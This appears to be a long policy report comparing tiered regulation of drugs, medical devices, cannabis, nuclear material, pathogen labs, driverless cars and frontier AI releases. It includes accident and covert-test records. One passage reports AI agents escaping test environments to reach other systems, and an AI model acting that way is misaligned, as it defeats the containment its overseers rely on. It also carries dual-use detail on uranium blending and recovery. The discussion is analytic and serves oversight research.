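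They also miss the drugs that companies never tried to develop. Suppose a stricter rule leads companies to drop the 500 least promising of 1,000 candidates, nine of which would have won approval. The success rate rises from 7.9% to 14%, but patients have nine fewer drugs. Conversely, Chancellor suggests that falling success rates may partly reflect companies taking on harder diseases, such as Alzheimer's. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) found more and better new devices after the FDA loosened its rules for certain types, which is some direct evidence that rules deter invention.

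The counts also don't show whether a different ladder would work better. The estimate of life years gained from early access uses the drugs' actual conversion dates as its baseline, but without the option of early sales, some companies might have finished their main trials faster, and others might never have started them. Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. Japan's four products were cell and gene therapies, while most American accelerated approvals were for cancer drugs, so the different failure rates could be due to the products as easily as the rules.

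## What happened when products were moved to another tier

Whether a product moves to another tier depends partly on who can request the move, what they must show and how long a decision takes.

### Who can ask for a lower tier

| Downgrade | Who can start it | What they must show | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device to a lower class | The FDA or any interested person | New information that lighter controls will keep the device safe and effective | Nearly ten years for soft contact lenses |
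| US prescription drug to sale without prescription | Usually the manufacturer, though anyone may petition | Consumers can choose and use the drug correctly without a doctor | About a year for the contraceptive pill Opill |
| US controlled drug to a lower schedule | The Justice Department, the health department or any interested party | Less potential for abuse, or an accepted medical use | Over four years so far for most cannabis |
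| Weakened strain out of the US select agent rules | Any person or laboratory | The strain does not pose a severe threat | No fixed deadline |
| AI model out of the EU's systemic-risk class, after the Commission has designated it | The developer | Objective, detailed and new reasons | First request after six months, with no deadline for a decision |

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, generally only have to register their factories. A Class II device must usually be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and a Class III device generally needs clinical evidence and full approval. Before the FDA moves an existing type of device to another class, it must publish a proposal, consider comments and hold a meeting of expert advisers.

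When the FDA considered allowing Opill to be sold without a prescription in 2022, the manufacturer had to show that women could use it properly without a doctor. The FDA had approved its active ingredient as a prescription contraceptive in 1973, but fifty years of prescription use had provided little evidence about unsupervised use, a common problem with evidence from a restricted tier. In the main study of unsupervised use, about 30% of participants reported taking more tablets than they had received, which made FDA reviewers doubt the data. The agency's outside advisers still supported the switch unanimously, and the FDA approved it in July 2023.

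A laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain excluded from the select agent rules. The Sterne strain of the anthrax bacterium, which farmers use as a livestock vaccine, qualifies because it lacks the genes for the capsule that helps the bacterium evade the immune system. If a modification restores an excluded strain's virulence, the full rules apply again without a new decision. An equivalent rule for AI would return a model to its higher tier once somebody retrained it to recover a dangerous ability.

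Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose request to remove a model from the systemic-risk class fails must wait another six months to try again. Because the class is defined partly by comparison with the most advanced models, a model might qualify for removal once rivals have overtaken it, without becoming less capable. Removing it makes some sense if defences have also improved, but otherwise the model is no safer than before. There is little experience so far of how the Commission will treat such requests.

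### The long case of cannabis

American law sorts drugs of abuse into five schedules, and Congress put cannabis in the strictest, Schedule I, in 1970. That schedule is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, which people may handle only for approved research. Doctors can prescribe drugs in Schedule III, such as ketamine.

The Justice Department normally moves a drug between tiers by formal rulemaking, weighing eight factors and relying on the health department for a medical evaluation. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that the department can also control a drug temporarily, with less fact-finding, to avoid an imminent hazard. It can therefore tighten controls faster than it can ordinarily loosen them.

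President Biden asked for a review of cannabis in October 2022. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the part of the Justice Department that usually makes these decisions, had long looked to well-controlled studies for proof of medical use. Schedule I makes such studies hard to do, so being in Schedule I could help keep a drug there. In August 2023 the health department recommended Schedule III after applying a new two-part test, according to the Drug Enforcement and Policy Center's *Timeline of Federal Marijuana Rescheduling 2022-2026* (2026). The two parts were whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with the drug's medical use and whether some credible science supported at least one such use. The recommendation depended on this change in the test as well as on evidence about cannabis.

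The Justice Department proposed the move in May 2024, but a judge stayed the hearing process in January 2025. The DEA's only administrative law judge retired that July (Gibson Dunn, *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*, 2026).

In April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, moved some cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III under a law that lets the attorney general schedule a drug to meet treaty obligations without the usual findings or procedures. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) applied the change from 28 April to cannabis in FDA-approved medicines and cannabis covered by a state medical licence. All other cannabis, including recreational cannabis, stayed in Schedule I, so identical plants can be in different schedules because their growers hold different licences. A licensed company can now register with the DEA and deduct ordinary business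 expenses from its federal taxes, and researchers can obtain cannabis from state-licensed suppliers.

Smart Approaches to Marijuana and the National Drug and Alcohol Screening Association filed a *Petition for Review* (2026) on 4 May, asking a federal appeals court to set the order aside. Nebraska, Indiana, and Louisiana filed their own petition on 22 May.

Meanwhile, the DEA held a new hearing on moving all cannabis to Schedule III, and its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) page has transcripts for 11 days of it. On 29 September the judge paused the case while deciding whether to admit a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, on weaknesses in how agencies schedule drugs. Hasse (2026) pointed out in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* that the report made no finding about cannabis, but it did find that the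 DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. This suggests the medical evaluation matters more than the hearing.

In October the judge refused to reopen the hearing but allowed further written arguments (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). The parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November, and the judge had yet to make a recommendation (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). The treaty shortcut was much faster, but it tested the evidence less openly, and a court may still overturn the result.

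### Lower tiers for changed material

A holder of nuclear material can avoid such arguments by changing the material itself.

Strongly irradiated reactor fuel that began in Category I or II may drop one category, but only until the dose rate a metre away falls below one gray per hour. After the first years, much of the penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, which loses half its activity about every 30 years. Fuel that gives 8 grays per hour at that stage would reach the threshold after three halvings, or roughly 90 years, and would then need the protection of its original category again. Lightly used fuel from a research reactor can reach it much sooner.

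Blending down is more lasting. The holder mixes highly enriched uranium with natural uranium until the mixture is suitable for an ordinary power reactor. Suppose somebody starts with 1 kg at 93% enrichment and wants 4.5%. If *x* is the weight of natural uranium in kilograms, the amount of uranium-235 before and after mixing must be equal:

0.93 + 0.0071*x* = 0.045(1 + *x*)

This gives *x* = 0.885 / 0.0379, or about 23 kg. Blending produces roughly 24 kg of reactor fuel material containing 1.1 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than at the start. The tier still falls, because the rules treat uranium-235 as less dangerous when it is dilute. For example, 10 kg of the original material would contain 9.3 kg of uranium-235 and be in Category I. Blending would turn it into about 244 kg of Category III material.

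Under a 1993 agreement, Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel by 2013. The usual estimate is that this was enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads. The fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of that time.

Blending is reversible in principle. Recovering the original kilogram from the 24 kg mixture would take about a quarter of the enrichment work needed to produce it from natural uranium, but it would also require an enrichment plant, which a thief is unlikely to have. The lower tier therefore protects reasonably well against theft, but less well against a government that owns such a plant.

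That is one reason the International Atomic Energy Agency also tracks low-enriched uranium. Its inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, end only when the agency determines that material has been consumed, diluted until unusable for any relevant nuclear activity, or made "practicably irrecoverable". Small amounts of uranium in glass blocks of waste can qualify, but spent fuel in a deep repository does not, because a country could dig it up.

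AI developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, which would be the nearest equivalent to blending down uranium. Removal is harder to verify, since a model that fails every question about viruses may recover the knowledge after a little retraining. No test measures a model's danger as directly as laboratory instruments measure uranium enrichment.

### Medical devices in lighter classes

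The best natural experiment on downgrading comes from Rogers's study of American medical devices (December 2025 version). It covers 12 device types, including soft contact lenses for daily wear, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II, and a larger number of lower-risk types that it moved from Class II to Class I.

Rogers compared the change in each reclassified type of device with the change over the same years in types whose class stayed the same. If patents on a reclassified type rose from 8 to 20 a year, while patents on similar types that kept their class rose from 8 to 10, the estimated effect would be 10 more patents a year. This removes trends that affect all devices, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

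Because that assumption matters so much, Rogers used three comparison groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices for similar medical problems, and devices that the FDA downgraded later. The groups had followed parallel trends for about a decade before the change. The study also left out Class III devices whose makers had petitioned for the move. Patents on those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, probably because companies petition when they have something ready to sell.

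After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new devices increased by between 140% and 337%, depending on the measure and comparison group, and later inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often. The number of new companies entering with a device rose by 600%, though from a base of only one every ten years per device type. Submissions from companies with the least experience of FDA approval rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced, which suggests that the old rules had protected established firms.

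The effects of moving from Class II to Class I were smaller. Patents rose by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant with Rogers's preferred comparison group. However, outpatient procedures that used the devices became 32% cheaper, whereas the earlier step from Class III to Class II had no clear effect on prices.

The price result is less certain than it looks. Insurance records do not list device prices, so Rogers used an AI model to match devices to medical procedures. The model matched only 15 of the 56 device types downgraded after 1996. Human coders matched 48, and with their matches the estimated fall in price was about 13%. Other AI models judged the AI's matches more accurate, which gives some support to the larger fall found with those matches, but AI models are hardly independent judges of another AI's work.

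The safety results are the most surprising. After moves from Class II to Class I, yearly reports of hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71%. Deaths also seemed to fall, but each device type had averaged only about one every five years. Moves from Class III to Class II brought no consistent change, although the preferred comparison suggested a worrying rise in hospitalisations. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler described an earlier version's safety results for that step as noisy and of mixed sign, and they still are.

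Rogers thinks safety improved because the threat of lawsuits took the place of stricter regulation. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers of many Class II devices substantial protection from injury claims, but makers of Class I devices did not have this protection. A company whose device moved to Class I therefore had more to lose if the device was dangerous. Two other results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which cannot use bankruptcy to escape a large claim as easily as small ones can. And when the FDA downgraded another group of devices in 2015, after the legal protection had ended, safety did not improve.

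Rogers also estimates that a device can be downgraded without becoming less safe about 30 years after its introduction if it is in Class III, and 63 years if it is in Class II. More than 80% of Class III device types have passed the 30-year point. These ages come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, and for Class II the link with age was statistically weak on one of the two safety measures. The estimates suggest that familiar devices are better candidates for downgrading, but they are less reliable as a timetable.

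The study has other limits. The FDA chose devices it already considered relatively safe, so the results do not show what would happen if it downgraded a device at random. The devices were also established types, and the safety data depend on people reporting injuries. Most of the counts are not adjusted for how many people used each device, although Rogers found a similar fall for the 15 types where that adjustment was possible.

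The most useful finding for AI is that lighter approval worked best when another control became stronger at the same time. Liability could be that control for ordinary harms, such as a model giving a customer bad medical advice. It would be a much weaker control for a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars, because even a large developer could not pay for the damage.

### Clozapine after 35 years

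In 2025 the FDA removed one of its oldest safety restrictions, which applied to clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that other medicines have not helped. Clozapine can cause agranulocytosis, the loss of most of a patient's infection-fighting white blood cells, and eight patients in Finland died after developing it in 1975. The FDA therefore required regular blood tests when it approved the drug in 1989. Under the later REMS, the FDA's programme for restricting risky drugs, patients needed a test weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and monthly after that. Doctors had to report the results before a pharmacy could keep supplying the drug.

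Advisers to the FDA voted 14 to 1 in November 2024 that the programme was no longer necessary. The agency stopped enforcing it in February 2025 and formally ended it that June. The drug's label still recommends the same tests, but pharmacies no longer have to see the results.

The case for removing the restriction was strong. Researchers had known since the early 1990s that the danger peaks at around three months and is much lower after the first year, yet patients had to submit tests for as long as they took the drug. Patients who missed a test could lose their supply and relapse. The restriction also discouraged doctors from prescribing a drug that reduces suicidal behaviour, and many patients who might have benefited never received it. A new version of the registry in 2021 was so disruptive that the FDA temporarily stopped enforcing parts of it.

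Clozapine's safety record may have looked reassuring because patients were being tested. In the first five years of American monitoring, 382 of about 99,500 patients developed agranulocytosis and 12 died from complications. Earlier experience had suggested there might be as many as 149 deaths. If some doctors now test less often, particularly those who rarely prescribe clozapine, deaths could rise.

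The FDA could have required blood tests only during each patient's first year of treatment, which would have removed most of the burden and kept most of the protection. Instead it kept the programme nearly intact for decades and then ended it completely. It will be harder to tell whether that was a mistake because the registry that collected the blood results is gone, though insurance claims and voluntary reports can provide some of the missing data.

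### Cruise and the driverless-car permits

California's rules for driverless cars show how a tiered permit system works when a regulator has to tighten restrictions quickly. In 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued three kinds of permit, which allowed a company to test cars with a safety driver, test them without one, or offer them for public use. The Public Utilities Commission separately decided whether the company could carry passengers and charge them.

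Moving to the next step depended mainly on evidence, much of it from the company itself, and each step required more. To test without a driver, for example, a company had to certify that the car could handle the roads and conditions the company had chosen without help, keep a communication link with the car and give the police instructions for dealing with it. The permits could also limit the area, speed and weather in which the cars operated.

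On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its driverless fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She was seriously injured.

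The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to show the whole video, but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. They also found that nobody had told the officials about the dragging aloud.

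Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the suspension moved it to a lower tier. Waymo kept operating because the DMV had acted only against Cruise, not against every company in the tier. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States. It never regained the Californian permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

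The DMV suspended Cruise three weeks after the crash, while the FDA has taken years to withdraw some drugs. But the DMV had an unusually clear case, with a known victim and a recording of what the car did. A slow increase in minor collisions, or a failure that only the company could see, would have been harder to act on. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

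### Clearances that nobody can take back

The DMV could restore its restriction because Cruise's cars were still under the company's control. Regulators can also restore restrictions on many of the products above. The Justice Department can move a drug back to Schedule I, and the FDA can put a device back in Class III, although patients who already have an implant may have to keep it. Restoring a restriction can stop harm from growing, though it does not undo earlier harm, and sudden withdrawal can cause new harm, as it did for clozapine patients who lost their supply.

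A regulator cannot withdraw a product once copies are out of reach. Suppose a product does 2 units of harm a month, and the regulator takes six months to notice the harm and one more to withdraw the product. The total harm is 14 units. If people keep using copies for five years, the total is 120. Halving the time to notice prevents 6 units of harm if the product can be withdrawn, but none if it can't, unless the discovery helps people defend themselves.

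In 1995, a virus that Australia hoped would control wild rabbits escaped from Wardang Island, off South Australia, where scientists were testing it in quarantine. Flies probably carried it. It reached the mainland that October and spread rapidly among rabbits. The authorities could not recall it, and in 1996 they approved its deliberate release across the country. The escape had in effect moved the virus to the widest tier before the tests were complete. Australia was fortunate that the virus was useful to farmers and did not infect people.

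Published AI weights are just as hard to recall, so monitoring after release is a poor substitute for testing beforehand. A developer can get some evidence by hosting a model for several months before publishing its weights. Meanwhile, it can watch how people misuse the model, correct faults and withdraw access if necessary. The irreversible step then comes last, as it does when researchers study a gene drive in cages before releasing it. Hosting won't show what people can do after removing the safeguards or retraining the model, so the developer has to test altered versions itself before publishing the weights.

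## What accident records and covert tests show about containment

A tier protects people only if its safeguards work in practice, and accident records and covert tests show some of the ways they fail.

### Infections and escapes from laboratories

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched a medical research index, an outbreak-reporting service and two biosafety databases for published accident reports in English, Chinese and German. Of the 164 reports they found, 94 described infections that met their criteria. These covered 309 infected people, eight of whom died.

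The researchers attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. Needlesticks and spills accounted for about 7% each, and the cause was unknown or unstated for 13%. The procedural-error category includes suspected as well as confirmed breaches.

The 69% also depends heavily on one bacterium. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounted for 154 of the 309 infections, including 109 in a single outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 American states. The researchers attributed 150 of the 154 to procedural error. Among the other 155 infections, procedural error accounted for 64, or about 41%, and was still the largest known cause.

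Most of the infections, 251, came from moderate-risk organisms (Risk Group 2). Risk Group 3 accounted for 39 and Risk Group 4 for three. The remaining infections came from organisms that had no risk group or one that varied between countries. Three of the seven people infected with *Neisseria meningitidis*, a moderate-risk organism that causes meningitis, died.

The researchers also found 16 escapes, 12 of which involved Risk Group 3 organisms. They counted a release as an escape if the organism got out of its cabinet or other first barrier, even if it stayed inside the laboratory. Twelve of the 16 also got past the laboratory's outer containment.

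One escape caused nearly all the known harm to people. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella*, which infected 10,528 people. The other 15 escapes caused just over 20 known human cases in total. The average number of cases per escape would therefore be a poor guide to the size of the next one, and a record could look reassuring for decades simply because it included no escape as large as Lanzhou's.

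### Live material that people thought was harmless

In five of the 16 escapes, the dangerous material had been in the wrong tier. Laboratories in the United States and Britain passed on live anthrax bacteria three times, believing the bacteria were dead. In 2014 an American laboratory received a flu sample accidentally contaminated with H5N1 bird flu. That year, staff moving laboratories at the National Institutes of Health also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. None of the five incidents made anyone ill.

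Better airlocks would not have prevented any of these incidents. Killing a sample downgrades it, so staff can then handle it in an ordinary laboratory or send it to colleagues. The only safeguard left is the test for live organisms, which can easily miss a few. If ten live spores remain in a batch and the laboratory tests 5% of it, the chance of finding none is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

A death in Chicago in 2009 shows another way a lower tier can be wrong. A researcher caught plague from a weakened strain that the American select agent rules excluded. The strain was weak because it had trouble acquiring iron, but the researcher had an undiagnosed condition that overloads the body with iron, which may have made up for the defect. The exclusion was reasonable for most people, but it assumed that nobody with such a condition would handle the strain.

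### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

Blacksell and colleagues attribute only one escape to an engineering failure. It happened in August 2007 at Pirbright, in southern England, where the Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, shared a site with Merial, a vaccine company. Both worked with foot-and-mouth virus, which rarely infects people but spreads so quickly among farm animals that Britain required its strictest containment for animal diseases.

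On 3 August the government confirmed the disease in cattle on a farm a few kilometres away. Genetic tests matched the virus to a strain from a British outbreak in 1967. That strain no longer circulated in animals, but both organisations used it, and Merial had recently been growing large volumes of it for vaccine.

Waste water from the site was treated chemically, then flowed through underground pipes to a second treatment plant. Some virus could survive the first treatment, so the pipes were as much a part of the containment as the doors and air filters. The pipes were old and damaged, and tree roots had got into them. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that contaminated water had probably leaked into the soil, perhaps helped by heavy rain in July, and that construction vehicles had then probably carried the soil off the site and along a road near the first farm. Investigators established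 the source of the strain and the state of the pipes fairly well, but had to infer how the virus travelled.

The institute, Merial and the agriculture department had discussed the pipes for several years without agreeing who would pay to replace them. The department was also in an awkward position because it licensed and inspected the site while funding much of the institute's research. The government later moved the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive.

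Britain announced in early September that it had eradicated the disease, but found more infected cattle within days. The outbreak reached eight farms. It cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry more than £100 million.

Pirbright's licence placed it in the right tier and required strong containment, but an inspector could have checked every door and filter without seeing a cracked pipe underground.

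### Why there is no failure rate for each level

It would be useful to know how often containment fails at each biosafety level. The published counts can't show this, because the number of reported infections depends on three things:

reported infections = people doing the work × chance that each is infected × share of infections that somebody reports.

Usually only the number of reported infections is known. Risk Group 2 organisms caused 6.4 times as many reported infections as Risk Group 3 organisms. If infections from both groups are equally likely to be reported, Risk Group 2 organisms pose a lower risk per person only if more than 6.4 times as many people work with them. If Risk Group 3 infections are three times as likely to be reported, that threshold rises to about 19 times as many people.

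Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011. The number of BSL-3 laboratories was unknown but probably several thousand, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008.

Blacksell and colleagues also sorted accidents by the organism's risk group rather than the laboratory's biosafety level, and the two can differ. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the virus that causes SARS escaped from BSL-3 laboratories in Singapore and China and from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. These cases do not show that BSL-4 laboratories are more dangerous than BSL-3 laboratories. One escape among 38 BSL-4 laboratories is a far higher rate than two among several thousand BSL-3 laboratories, but the BSL-4 rate is based on a single accident,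 and the laboratories may have done very different amounts of work with the virus.

Reporting is also poor. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Canada does, and its figures suggest that the published literature misses many infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in six years. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian infections in nearly 22 years, about one-eleventh of the yearly rate in the official system. Most of the people infected in the nine incidents were well educated and experienced, which suggests that more training would not prevent every accident.

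The number of infections found also depends on the search method. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues extended the period to 2024 in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* and found 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review. The three extra years are unlikely to account for most of the difference.

### The American select agent figures

The United States has better records for its select agents, the dangerous organisms and toxins that laboratories must register to keep. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft. A release here means that a worker was exposed or the material got past its first barrier. No release caused an illness or spread outside a laboratory.

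Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 reports. Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories often do not know that a sample contains a select agent until they have worked on it, sometimes on an open bench. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 were at unregistered laboratories. The strict rules for registered laboratories could not have protected them, because those rules apply only after someone has identified the organism.

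Registered laboratories submitted 83 reports of releases, and 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents, which gives about nine reported releases per 1,000 approved people. Of the registered organisations, 28% had approval for BSL-2 work, 77% for BSL-3 and 3% for BSL-4, with some approved for more than one level. The annual report does not divide the releases by level, so the figures cannot be used to compare release rates in BSL-2 and BSL-3 rooms.

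More reports are not necessarily a bad sign. Laboratories submitted 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, or about 91 a year, and 11 of those described infections. The 273 reports in 2024 described none, though about five would be expected at the earlier rate. Laboratories may now report more minor incidents or treat exposed workers faster, and either would be an improvement.

Losses can also look worse than they are. Eight of the nine in 2024 were record-keeping errors, such as failing to note that staff had used or destroyed a sample, and in the other case the laboratory recovered what it had lost. These errors are still a weakness, because a laboratory with inaccurate records might not notice a theft.

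### Covert tests of radioactive-source licences

Covert tests have a denominator, since the investigators know how many attempts they made. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published three rounds of tests of the controls on radioactive sources. The last two rounds concerned Category 3 sources, just below the two categories with the strictest American security rules. In the 2007 round, devices from two suppliers added up to a Category 3 quantity. The results come from GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) and GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022):

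| Report | Attempts | Successes | Quantity within reach | Response by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 licence applications | 1 | Category 3, by adding up devices from two suppliers | Briefly suspended licensing, then generally required a visit or meeting before granting a new licence |
| 2016 | 3 licence applications | 1 | Category 2, by adding up Category 3 sources | Gave officials more training and, in 2019, required visits to all unknown applicants |
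| 2022 | 3 orders from sellers | 2 | Category 3 from each seller | Reminded sellers of the existing rules and considered a stricter one |

The third order in the last round failed because somebody recognised the licence as fraudulent, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

Four of the eight attempts succeeded. The first two rounds tested regulators and the last tested sellers, so the attempts were not random trials of a single system. Even if they had been, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The results show that the controls could fail, but not how often they would fail against a real criminal.

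Visits helped stop applications but did not always work. In 2007, GAO withdrew one application after state officials said they would visit. In the 2016 round, officials visited all three applicants. Two of those visits stopped the application, but in the third case the official accepted the applicant's assurances without examining important parts of the business.

The main remaining gap is that the NRC doesn't require sellers to confirm a buyer's Category 3 licence with the regulator. Its staff drafted a rule requiring this, but the commissioners tied 2–2 in March 2024 and the rule failed. GAO reported no further action on its recommendation by March 2026. The NRC was also planning harder-to-forge licences and expected to finish that work in early 2027.

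The dispute is partly about which harms matter. NRC (2007) said that the radiation from a bomb made with the devices GAO could have bought would be comparable to that from a medical scan of the chest and stomach. The agency told The Washington Times (2024) that it still looked mainly at prompt deaths and direct radiation injuries. GAO also counts the cost of contamination, and estimates that dispersing a Category 3 quantity could cause billions of dollars in damage.

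Both could be right, since a source that is unlikely to kill anybody could still force people to leave part of a city. The international categories are based on injury to people close to a source, so they are a poor guide to cleanup costs. Checking a licence by phone also takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if Category 3 sources are much less dangerous than Category 2 ones.

### Lost and stolen nuclear material

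The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was lost, stolen, traded illegally or otherwise handled without permission. From 1993 to the end of 2024, countries reported 4,390 incidents, 147 of them in 2024. About 350 involved confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. Many of the others were mundane, such as contaminated scrap metal or a discarded radioactive source.

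Reporting to the database is voluntary. More than 140 countries take part, but the 168 incidents reported for 2023 came from only 31 of them. The others may have had nothing to report, missed an incident or kept quiet about one. The database also can't include a theft nobody has noticed. A country may report more incidents simply because its police and border guards search more and have good radiation detectors.

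These counts don't give a failure rate for each category of nuclear material either. Calculating one would require knowing how much material was in each category, how long people held it and how many attempts at theft failed.

### Routine work, lower tiers and silence

Many of the known failures involved ordinary tasks. The Lanzhou factory used old disinfectant, people at Pirbright put off a repair, and an official in the 2016 test did not look closely enough. The distinction between human error and equipment failure is often arbitrary, so these cases do not show that human error matters more. The leaking pipe at Pirbright counts as an engineering failure, but it leaked partly because people had not agreed to replace it.

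In April 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its separate requirement for holders of the two most dangerous categories of radioactive source to maintain and test alarms and other security equipment. It argued that holders would notice a fault in normal use. This is plausible for an alarm that staff set every evening, but less so for a part that matters only in an emergency. Normal use can also fail to reveal a fault, as at Pirbright, where the pipes still carried waste water away while they leaked.

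The agency also proposed to end weekly checks that Category 2 sources are still in place, partly because workers handle many of them every day. Workers don't handle sources in long-term storage that often. Holders would still have to detect unauthorised removal, but the weekly check is useful when the detection system has failed or an insider has bypassed it.

The purpose of grading is to spend less on smaller hazards, so weaker controls and more failures may be acceptable in lower tiers. The danger is greater when several lower-tier items add up to a higher-tier one, as in the 2016 test, or when something dangerous is in a lower tier by mistake, as with the live anthrax. Cheap checks at the boundary between tiers, such as confirming a licence or testing more of a supposedly dead sample, address these problems without applying the strictest rules to everybody.

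Containment has also failed in AI testing. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and reached other systems, and the European Commission raised this with both companies. These disclosures don't give a failure rate either, because there is no count of comparable tests in which nothing escaped.

People who report an accident may face blame, expense or a halt to their work, so any regime that relies on their reports is likely to miss some accidents. Mandatory reporting helps only if people admit to accidents that inspectors would not otherwise discover. The select agent programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024, despite the 83 releases at registered laboratories. This apparent leniency may be justified, because laboratories would probably report fewer accidents if each report put their registration at risk.

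It is still reasonable to believe that higher containment levels make the same work safer, because their filters, inward airflow and sealed cabinets block known routes of infection. But this is mainly an inference from how the equipment works, since the accident counts do not compare similar work at different levels. Laboratories could test it more directly by releasing harmless marker microbes inside the containment and looking for them outside. In its 2022 test, GAO similarly avoided the hazard by refusing delivery of the radioactive sources its investigators had bought, which went back to the sellers.

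## What the first graded releases of AI models show

The evidence on graded release of AI models comes from a handful of decisions that two companies and one government have made since May 2025. AI has no record comparable to the thousands of drug programmes or the decades of laboratory accident reports.

| Date | Model | Decision | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | General release with ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic |
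| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Access for about 50 selected partners | Anthropic |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | General release of Fable 5, with Mythos 5 for trusted partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No access for foreign nationals | US government |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | General release, with the strongest cyber functions only for selected users | OpenAI |
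| November 2026 | New frontier Claude models | Pause in general release | Anthropic |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing which of its tiers the model belonged in. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. In one small trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. This was worrying, but the trial tested only written plans, and producing a working weapon requires much more.

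Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, so it applied the safeguards without deciding whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the safeguards, but that the company started preparing them early because it expected a later model might. Biosafety rules treat some unfamiliar microbes the same way, keeping work with them at BSL-4 until there are enough data to move it to a lower level.

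Anybody could still use Opus 4. Classifiers screened conversations for help with weapons, and Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights. One measure limited how fast data could leave the servers that held the weights, so a thief would need more time to copy such a large file and staff would have a better chance of noticing. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

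Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. There is no public sign that it did. Later tests of biological risk were ambiguous, and Anthropic's present policy is to keep ASL-3 protections or better for models with this ability. The provisional tier thus seems to have become the normal one without anyone establishing whether Opus 4, the first model in it, belonged there.

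This is partly because, by the time a slow laboratory trial produces results, the model is old and the company has little reason to reclassify it. A right to downgrade is much more useful to the maker of a contraceptive pill, who may sell the same product for fifty years.

Critics were more concerned about the upper levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that Anthropic had called its step "precautionary and provisional", and objected that the company had not kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic had dropped that promise from a later version of its policy. This shows how easily a company can change its rules for the next tier before reaching it, though it does not show that Opus 4 was unsafe.

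### Claude Mythos and the wider release in June

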